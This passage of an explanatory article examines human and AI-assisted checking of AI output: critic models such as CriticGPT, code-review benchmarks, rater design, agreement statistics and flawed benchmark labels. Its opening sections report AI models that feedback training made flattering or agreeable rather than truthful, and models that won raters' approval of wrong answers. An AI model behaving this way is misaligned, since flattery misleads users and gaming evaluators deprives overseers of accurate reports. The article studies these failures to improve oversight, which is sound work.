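The original reading experiments are therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the source, as when a rater never opens the annual report. It's unclear how often that happens in commercial training, but it's most likely with long documents and specialist subjects.

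### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic. Human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and optimising answers for a preference model's scores sometimes made them more agreeable but less truthful. This could be partly because raters like agreement and partly because someone who holds a false belief can't easily catch an answer that repeats it.

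*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update.

This case doesn't settle the dispute about Wen's experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can make deployed systems mislead people, but they attribute the known cases to feedback from users rather than hired raters. A user may click thumbs-up simply because they are pleased, whereas a rater usually has instructions and perhaps time to check. The flattery was also easy to see once people looked for it, unlike a subtle error in a long argument.

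### Training on correctness instead

Developers can do without ratings when software can check the answers, as with maths problems that have known solutions or programs that have tests. Wen and colleagues tried this as a comparison, rewarding the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure, which is much safer than approving a wrong answer.

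Automatic marking can also miss flaws. The two-test reward was automatic, and training on it raised the students' approval without making the programs more correct. A fuller set of tests misses fewer flaws, but the maintainers in METR's study still rejected many patches that had passed a benchmark's tests.

Many tasks have no such tests. In a 2024 comment that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the target of RLHF as "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans". He asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. A developer can check automatically whether a summary gets the sales figure right, but someone still has to judge whether it leaves out the most important part of the report. A critic model can help with that judgement if it catches what the rater would miss.

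## Help from AI critics and other tools

A rater who checks a chatbot's summary of an annual report has to pick out a suspicious sentence, compare it with the report and decide whether it is wrong. Software can help with each of these steps:

| What the software does | What the rater still has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the sales figure | Find the true figure and compare | The figure is fine, or the rater skips everything without a highlight |
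| Shows the page of the report with the true figure | Compare the two figures | The page is about a different year |
| Gives the verdict that the summary is wrong | Decide whether to believe it | The rater accepts a mistaken verdict |

A *critic model* is an AI system that points out possible flaws to a human rater. It usually quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it, giving some evidence and often a verdict.

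All three kinds of help can lead to *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output or advice with too little checking. A rater may report an error that isn't there because the software flagged it, or approve a bad summary because the software flagged nothing. If a critic is usually right, a rater can reasonably accept its flag with less evidence from elsewhere. Reliance becomes a bias when the rater trusts the critic more than its record justifies, or stops checking independently. In the experiment with the rigged version of ChatGPT, people kept following its advice to use an insecure method even after warnings.

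Evidence should reduce this risk because it makes checking quick. A rater can compare two sales figures in seconds, but has to go back through the whole report to check a verdict given without evidence.

### Early critics for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a critic helped people find flaws in summaries. The researchers trained one OpenAI language model both to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

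Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. These people wrote some summaries as well as they could and made others misleading by deliberately including a flaw that was hard to detect. Half the time, labellers saw up to eight criticisms by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

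With the critic's help, labellers criticised 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A list of complaints may simply make people harsher. The misleading summaries are a better test because their writers had recorded the flaws they planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic.

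The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The share they judged valid was about the same without help (73%) as with it (71%). If labellers had merely become more suspicious, this share would probably have fallen, so the critic seems to have improved their ability to find flaws. But labellers with help wrote more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones. The average number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

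When labellers had the model's help, most of the criticisms they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They therefore contributed mainly by choosing among its suggestions. Even with this help, they missed the planted flaw more than half of the time.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could detect a poor answer but not describe what was wrong with it. Such a model might judge answers accurately but give a rater little to check.

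### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT.

They used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to insert subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The second set consisted of bugs that raters had already reported in ChatGPT's code, so they were more natural but easier to spot.

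The contractors who reviewed the programs had a median of five years' Python experience. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run it. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when the researchers prompted it to criticise the code. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

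In another condition, contractors started from a CriticGPT review and could keep, edit or delete its comments or add their own. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews covered serious problems more completely than those of contractors without help. The reviews also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though contractors without help invented the fewest bugs.

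For bugs that raters had reported, other contractors preferred the joint reviews by a person and CriticGPT to unaided human reviews in 60.4% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided human ones in 62.8%, so by this measure adding a person did not improve on CriticGPT alone. People helped by removing problems that CriticGPT had wrongly reported. These figures measure preferences, which may partly reflect style, and contractors often disagreed about which review was better.

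In one review, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT's solution to the folder task from the security experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which a program must refuse to open files outside "/safedir". The solution worked out the full path first, which blocked paths such as "/safedir/../private". But it then checked only whether the path began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would pass. CriticGPT quoted this check, explained the problem and suggested a safer function. It also exaggerated other issues, such as the program opening files only for reading. A reviewer who couldn't tell the serious problem from the exaggerated ones might spend as long on each.

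#### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism in view, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without the critic, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

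The critic clearly found errors that the first raters had missed, but it probably didn't make the second raters four times as good at finding them. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some second raters may also have accepted a bad criticism. In the other 76% of cases, a rater read a criticism that revealed no serious problem.

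#### Where the critic made no difference

An experiment in the same paper directly measured whether contractors could choose the correct program. They had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, without running either. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

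ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to these problems, while the critic got only one attempt at each review. A critic with more computing time might have done better, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test this in any depth.

### How many false leads to accept

A critic that reports more problems finds more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. For each program, their system generated 28 possible reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

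reward model's score + *w* × number of passages criticised

Raising *w* favours longer reviews, so it works rather like lowering a human rater's criterion. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the most accurate ratings for RLHF. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

OpenAI later chose shorter lists for programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can search a whole project and run code, and the team deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They worried that programmers would ignore or bypass a reviewer that wasted their time. Their rule for whether a comment is worth making amounts to this, where *p* is the chance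 that it is right:

value = *p* × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm causes another ten minutes of needless work. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix, the chance must be more than 75%. The threshold should therefore vary with the kind of problem.

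Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance when software checks code automatically during training. Catching as many errors as possible matters more there because false alarms don't waste a programmer's time.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but the share that were correct could be higher or lower, because programmers may change sound code just to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment about a trivial problem.

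#### Places the critic doesn't flag

Fewer false alarms may make people trust the reviewer more, including when it finds nothing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose 30 of 100 patches contain a bug, and the reviewer comments on 21 of these and on 20 of the 70 patches without bugs. Of the 59 patches with no comments, nine still contain a bug. A patch with a clean review therefore has about a 15% chance of containing a bug, down from 30%, which is useful but not low enough to justify skipping human review.

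*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews available. The AI reviews changed which parts of the code the developers focused on, and the developers found more of the minor problems. But they found no more of the serious ones, saved no time and were no more confident.

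The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result sounds less encouraging than the CriticGPT results. In the CriticGPT experiment, McAleese and colleagues measured whether a review covered the serious problems, which a contractor could achieve by keeping the critic's comments. If a critic's comments are mostly about minor problems, following them closely can leave less time for everything else.

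### Bugs that people caught and bugs they missed

Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University also built CRBugBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents review code. Its public part has 1,000 patches from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people eventually found and fixed.

In about half of the patches, a reviewer pointed out the bug before the project accepted the patch. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug and someone fixed it later. For these, the researchers looked up which earlier patch had last changed the faulty lines, then used an AI model to filter out cases where that patch hadn't caused the bug. They examined 40 of the resulting bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material available.

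Each agent reviewed a patch without knowing that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Three AI models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had the bug among its top five findings for 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before acceptance and 64.2% of those they had missed. For a set of exactly 1,000 bugs, split evenly, that gives roughly these numbers:

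| | Agent found | Agent missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught before acceptance | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People missed until later | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

The agent found 71.9% of the bugs overall, and Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50%. These figures can't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person, because the human score depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. They took half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those that reviewers had missed. If they had taken 80% from the first group, humans would have scored 80%. They say they came across the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, but they had searched for them in different ways, and they accept that the balance will vary between projects.

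The paper also reports that people and the agent together can catch 82.1% of the bugs, counting the 500 that people caught and the 321 that only the agent found. Nobody worked with the agent, so the figure assumes that reviewers would recognise every correct finding and still catch everything they had caught without help. The set also excludes bugs that nobody has ever found, so such a team could catch a smaller share of all bugs.

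The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 averaged about six findings per patch, and at most one or two would have matched the known bug. The others could be real but unrecorded bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes, and a reviewer would have to check them to find out.

#### What the agents overlooked

Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%.

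Bugs that were visible in the changed lines were easier for the agents to find than those that required knowledge of the rest of the project. This partly explains why performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 patches from two private company projects. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the public code may have been.

In one case, a code comment and the patch description both stated what the code was supposed to do, and every model accepted the faulty line as correct. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake. The agent's review would then reinforce it, because it would look like independent confirmation.

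### What a useful team needs

An aid improves the result if it catches flaws that the person would miss and the person can tell its good flags from its bad ones. As long as the person keeps checking as carefully as before, the team's hit rate is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *k*

Here *h* is the share of flaws the person finds alone, *a* is the share of the remaining flaws the aid flags, and *k* is the share of those correct flags the person accepts. The benchmark's 82.1% comes from an *h* of 0.5, an *a* of 0.642 and a *k* of 1. If reviewers accepted only half of the agent's correct findings on bugs they had missed, the team would catch about 66% of the bugs.

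Automation bias lowers *h*. If reviewers read only the code the agent flagged, they would miss the 102 bugs that people caught and the agent did not. Even if they accepted all its correct findings, they would catch at most 71.9% of the bugs, the same as the agent alone.

*k* depends on what the reviewer knows and on the evidence that comes with the flag. Anyone can check a critic's claim that `count_pages` returns three pages for ten items by running the function. But if the critic's comment is that a premium calculation should use the actual number of days in the year, a reviewer who doesn't know the insurance convention has to check the contract to judge it. A comment that quotes the contract would help this reviewer much more than one that only calls the calculation wrong.

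The formula leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who accepts every flag has a *k* of 1 but also accepts all the invented bugs.

### Whether people and models misjudge the same images

Researchers can give people and models the same items to find out how much their mistakes differ. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, did this with the kind of photographs submitted as evidence in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators each make a counterpart of every one. The task was to judge whether an image was real, so the results show how well people and models identify an image's origin, not how well they spot its flaws.

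Each of the 136 participants judged ten real and ten synthetic images, which produced 2,720 responses, including 146 of "unsure". Four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400 images. Leaving out the "unsure" answers, the results were:

| | Synthetic images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 0% |
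| Qwen3-VL | 32.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.2% | 0% |

The models tended to misjudge the same images. The correlation between two models' results across images ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, whereas four detectors with the same average hit rate but unrelated errors would all have missed only about 10%. Adding a second or third model therefore helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. The same problem can arise when several people pool their judgements.

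People and models could correct some of each other's mistakes. On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong, while the reverse was true for 10.4%. The majority of both groups was wrong on 15.2%.

One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models confidently classified it as real. People did worse than the models on real receipts. They wrongly flagged 51.3% of them, often because of creases and warped paper, while the models flagged none.

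People and models may make more similar errors than the correlations suggest. Each image had only about 2.6 human judgements on average, so chance strongly affected whether people got it right, which alone would weaken the correlation with the models. People and models also found almost the same generators hard. Both did best on images from Qwen-Image-Plus, where people caught 93.0% and the models caught an average of 97.6%. Both did worst on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, where people caught 48.5% and the models only 5.9%. A team of people and models would therefore be weakest against the most convincing fakes.

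#### Which verdicts to trust

In this test, these models were much more reliable when they called an image synthetic than when they called it real. Every image they called synthetic was synthetic, although 200 real photographs are too few to rule out occasional false alarms. If half of the images were synthetic, about 40% of those that GPT-5.1 called real would be synthetic.

The models' stated confidence wouldn't help a person decide which verdicts to believe. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave its confidence as 5 out of 7, and only 29% of the time when it gave 7. (Six-sevenths of the images were synthetic, which makes a model that usually answers "real" look especially bad.)

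GPT-5.1's explanations wouldn't help much either. When it called an image real, 96% of its explanations relied on stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible artefacts, compared with 14% of people's. These phrases would fit almost any photograph, so they give the reader nothing specific to check.

No participant saw a model's verdict, so the study can't show how people would use one. Someone who accepted every verdict from GPT-5.1 would no longer flag real receipts as fake, but would catch less than a third of the fakes.

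## Designing rating tasks and combining raters

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that summarises company reports hires people to check 1,000 summaries. The developer has to decide what to ask them, what they can consult, how long they get and how to pay them. If several people check the same summary, the developer also needs a rule for combining their answers.

### What to ask

The quickest task is to give each summary one overall score. But a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't show whether the rater missed a wrong sales figure or saw it and thought it minor. Separate questions, such as "Do all the figures match the report?", make the rater consider each type of flaw. In span annotation, raters mark the words they object to, so another person can check exactly what they objected to.

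Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared three formats for judging translations from English to German:

| Format | What the rater does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Scores the passage from 0 to 100 | Translators or bilingual speakers |
| Marks, then score | Marks each error as minor or major, then scores the passage | Translators or bilingual speakers |
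| Typed marks | Marks each error and gives its severity and category | Trained experts |

Marking each error and its type can cost about ten times as much per passage as giving an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues ranked 12 translation systems and a human translator using three formats: typed error marks, error marks followed by a score, and overall scores alone. They then compared the results with an earlier expert ranking. Both formats with error marks put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as the experts. Overall scores alone did clearly worse, and placed the human translation in the second group although the experts had rated it best. The researchers think this is because overall scores depend more on how fluently a text reads. The experts had used typed marks, which gave that format an advantage, but the cheaper marks-then-score format did just as well.

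The choice of raters also made a big difference. When two teams used the marks-then-score format on the same translations, one marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other marked 1.00. The earlier experts had marked 3.37, but a new team of experienced annotators using typed marks found only 0.53. If one team rates the old chatbot and another rates the new one, a developer could easily mistake a difference between teams for a difference between chatbots.

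Asking raters about each type of flaw separately can reveal changes that an average hides. In *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers judged 50 images that AI systems had tried to repair. For each image, they answered separate yes-or-no questions about structural flaws, physics flaws and distortion. When the paper's own system made several repairs instead of one, the rate of physics flaws fell from 25% to 12%, but distortion rose from 16% to 19%. The average fell only from 19% to 16%. The paper gives no rates for untouched photographs, so some of the remaining "flaws" may be false alarms.

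A checklist is a longer list of such questions. It reminds raters of checks they might skip, but they may stop looking for problems that aren't on it, so the last item should be for reporting any other problems.

### Sources, time and pay

Raters need the means to check an output and a reason to use them. Checking a sales figure requires the annual report, and testing `count_pages` requires a way to run it. Hosking's crowdworkers could look facts up, but they were paid per answer, which gave them little reason to do so.

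A second pass is a good use of any budget for extra rating time. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review passages already marked for errors. Translators who reviewed their own marks added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number, depending on the languages, and deleted about a tenth of the old ones. Those who reviewed a colleague's marks added 55% to 59% and deleted 21% to 25%. The translators therefore mostly found errors missed in the first pass, and they found more when reviewing a colleague's work.

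An AI system can also mark likely errors before raters begin. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found that this cut raters' time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. But time per error also falls if raters end up with more marks. When Riley and colleagues tried a similar method, the time for the whole task fell by only 12% for one language pair and 2% for the other.

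How raters are paid affects their criterion for flagging a flaw. A flat fee per summary rewards speed, so it encourages raters to approve anything that looks fine. A bonus for each flag encourages them to flag more. If a correct flag earns $1 and a false alarm costs $0.25, raters gain on average by flagging whenever the chance of a flaw is above 20%. With a $1 penalty, the threshold is 50%. The developer can base pay on correctness only for summaries whose flaws someone already knows.

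Practice items also need known answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened problems for the coding benchmark that METR later used. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 problems for entry tests that every developer had to pass. The developers also got detailed feedback while learning the task. Feedback probably matters more than repetition alone. Milička's Czech readers improved only when they learned the right answers, and Pavão saw little improvement when people took his image test again.

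### Controls

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 summaries have flaws, so to measure how many the raters miss, the developer can plant errors in 50 sound summaries and mix them in. If a rater catches 30 of the 50, the hit rate is 60%, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 14 percentage points. This rate applies to natural errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot. To measure false alarms, the developer adds summaries that an expert has checked against the report and found sound.

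Planted errors can also test people who review other raters' flags. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to words that none of three earlier raters had flagged. Reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged for one language pair and 24.8% for the other. A few reviewers accounted for much of the problem, including one who left 78.8% unchanged. Without the planted marks, that reviewer would have seemed to be agreeing with a careful colleague.

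A third control is output from a visibly poor system. If raters can't tell even this output from good work, the test is too weak to show anything about a better system.

#### The slide study

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDEFORGE*, used two of these controls to test an AI system that takes existing presentation slides apart and rebuilds them in editable form. Eight people saw one slide at a time and judged whether it was human-made or AI-generated:

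| Source of the slide | Judged AI-generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 23.6% | – |
| SlideForge, the new system | 10.7% | −0.52 |
| SlideCoder | 33.3% | 0.29 |
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 1.47 |

Raters called only 10.7% of SlideForge's slides AI-generated, but that figure alone would mean little, because they might hardly ever call anything AI-generated. They also flagged almost a quarter of the slides people had made and 77.4% of Claude Code's, so they were willing to use the label and could recognise AI work when the signs were clear. If they had flagged only 20% of Claude Code's slides, the low figure for SlideForge would not have been evidence that its slides looked human.

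Raters suspected SlideForge's slides less often than the originals, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Zheng and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that the rebuilt slides were easier to recognise as AI-generated. Each person judged between 10 and 20 slides, so there were at most 160 judgements across all four sources. The test was large enough to detect a system as obvious as Claude Code, but it didn't reliably separate SlideCoder's slides from the human originals either (p = 0.68). A control with subtler faults would have shown how small a difference the test could detect.

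The study also measured only whether raters thought a slide was AI-generated. SlideCoder's slides matched the originals less closely than Claude Code's on the paper's automatic similarity measures, but raters suspected SlideCoder's much less. Raters never saw two versions of the same slide, so they couldn't have noticed a changed number in a chart.

### Agreement between raters

Controls take work to prepare, so developers often check whether raters agree instead. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but this is misleadingly high when flaws are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 summaries, with six in common. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither flagged, or 92% in total. But two people who each flagged 10 at random would agree on about 82%.

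*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, which Dou and colleagues used for their readers' marks, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

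Alpha is also about 0.56 for these two raters, but it can handle any number of raters, missing answers, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

Neither statistic takes the correct answers into account. If two reviewers both believe that insurers always divide by 365, they will approve the same faulty premium calculations and reject the same sound ones, and their kappa could be 1.

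In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people rated how artificial 320 AI-generated faces looked. Their ratings were highly consistent (0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's), but only 82 of the faces reliably looked AI-generated. The raters shared an idea of what an AI face looks like, and most of the faces didn't match it.

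Low agreement between raters isn't always a bad sign, because two careful raters who each find half of the flaws in a long document will often find different ones. Riley and colleagues measured how closely raters' marks matched, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between separate groups of raters was 0.31 to 0.35 after one pass and 0.36 to 0.39 after both groups had done a second pass. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that the marks improved, which is reasonable because the groups worked on different sets of marks. But professionals with similar training may still overlook the same errors.

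### Pooling raters' flags

Suppose three raters each catch 60% of flawed summaries and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%. But all three will pass a sound summary only 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so someone flags the other 27.1%. The developer can also require two flags or three. With 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are flawed, the rules compare like this:

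| Rule for rejecting a summary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flaws caught | Sound summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone flags it | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 |
| Any of three flags it | 93.6% | 27.1% | about 19 | about 266 |
| At least two of three flag it | 64.8% | 2.8% | about 13 | about 27 |
| All three flag it | 21.6% | 0.1% | about 4 | about 1 |

Requiring two raters to flag an item hardly raises the hit rate above one rater's, but it removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms. Accepting a flag from any rater suits cases where a miss would do serious harm, especially if a more careful person then checks everything flagged.

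#### When raters make the same mistakes

These figures are too high if the same flaws are hard for everyone. If every rater catches the same 60% of flaws, the group also catches 60%, however many raters there are. In a less extreme case, each rater catches 90% of the easier half of the flaws and 30% of the harder half. Each rater still catches 60% on average, but three together catch 83%.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater when most raters misjudge the same item. Pavão's participants judged some images correctly 87% of the time and others only 26% of the time. If five of them voted independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on the easier images and 11% on the harder ones. Voting worked well for Russell's five frequent AI users, whose majority misjudged only one of 300 articles, because the others could outvote the reader who was misled by o1-Pro's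 use of contractions.

Raters who discuss an item before judging it aren't independent, so adding more of them can't correct a bias they all share. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where users decide together whether pictures and videos are real. The group was right about 72.3% of 285 posts. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones, a d′ of about 1.3. Over the year, the odds that it would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month.

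Discussion did help useful evidence stand out. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, but this kind of evidence was 4.3 times as common in the forum's automatic summaries of the discussion.

#### Asking a second person only when needed

Three raters cost three times as much as one, but if the first two agree, the third can't change a majority vote. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to combining people with AI. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. The researchers tested this rule on existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfakes and news headlines. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing one person the AI's verdict, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

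When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse. In settling disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, so cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, so the gains outweighed the losses, but they might not with a weaker system.

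### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Overlap between raters can also help estimate how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one rater finds 12 flaws in a long AI-written report, another finds 10, and six are the same, so together they have found 16. The second rater found six of the first rater's 12, so that person seems to catch about half of the flaws. If 10 is about half, the report has about 20 flaws, and neither rater found about four of them.

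This method is called *capture–recapture*, after the way biologists estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The formula is

estimated total = (first rater's flaws × second rater's flaws) / flaws in common

The method requires only the number of flaws each inspector found alone and the number both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. A team loses this information if it merges its raters' lists without recording who found what.

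Flaws that are hard for everyone to find make the estimate too low. Suppose the report has 20 easy flaws, which each rater has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each rater will find about 18 flaws (16 easy and two hard), and about 13 will be the same, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The raters have found about 23 between them, so the estimate implies that about two are left, when there are really about 17. The overlap is large because the raters are good at finding easy flaws, but the formula uses it to measure how good they are at finding all flaws.

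Other problems push the estimate up. If one rater checks figures and the other checks wording, they will find few flaws in common even if they miss very little between them. False alarms also raise the estimate. If each rater in the first example also reports three flaws that don't exist, and these are all different, the estimate rises from 20 to 32.5.

A small overlap makes the estimate unreliable, and with no overlap the formula fails because it divides by zero. Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 19.4 in the first example. It always produces an answer, though the answer may be worthless. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case in which one tool found no errors of a certain type and another found 12. The formula gives a total of 12, which implies that no errors are left to find, but a checker who finds nothing provides no evidence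 about what the other one missed.

More elaborate versions allow for differences between flaws or between raters. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes several that software researchers use to predict how many bugs remain. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. No version can count flaws that none of the raters could recognise, such as a wrong insurance convention when nobody on the team knows the right one. Planting a few such errors would at least show that the raters miss them.

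### When the reference labels are wrong

All these methods for measuring raters rely on someone knowing the right answers, which even careful screening doesn't guarantee. For SWE-bench Verified, three developers independently checked each of 1,699 coding problems for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of problems in which at least one developer reported a serious fault, accepting that this would discard some good ones, and chose the final 500 from those that remained. Epoch AI was confident, partly because of this screening, that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

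*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program with a different function name would fail. Another problem described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

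OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty.

A screen that catches most faults can still leave many behind when most of the original material is faulty, which helps explain how so many faults could get past three developers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidate problems are faulty, and three reviewers have the same 60% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate as before. If any flag removes a problem, they will catch 93.6% of the faulty ones. About 38 of the 330 problems they keep, or 12%, will still be faulty. More will remain if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

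Faulty labels can also make a worse answer score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the description never mentioned. Its success therefore came partly from relevant material in its training data.

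OpenAI recommended the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew that advice. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Five engineers then judged each suspect task before seeing an AI system's analysis of it, which kept their first opinions independent. They marked 249 tasks as broken, while the AI-assisted review marked 200. Neither review could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

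The SWE-bench Verified audit had a similar gap because OpenAI looked at problems that its model often failed. It was therefore likely to find tests that reject good programs but unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. An audit of a chatbot's summaries would have the same gap if it covered only those on which the raters and the reference labels disagreed, so it should also include a random sample of those on which they agreed.

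## Checking AI output at work

Developers tell the raters they hire to look for flaws, but a doctor approving AI-drafted messages gets no such prompt and has patients waiting. Most of the drafts are probably fine, and the doctor may never learn which errors got through. As in other searches for rare targets, these conditions encourage the doctor to search less and to need more evidence before objecting.

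### Doctors and drafted replies

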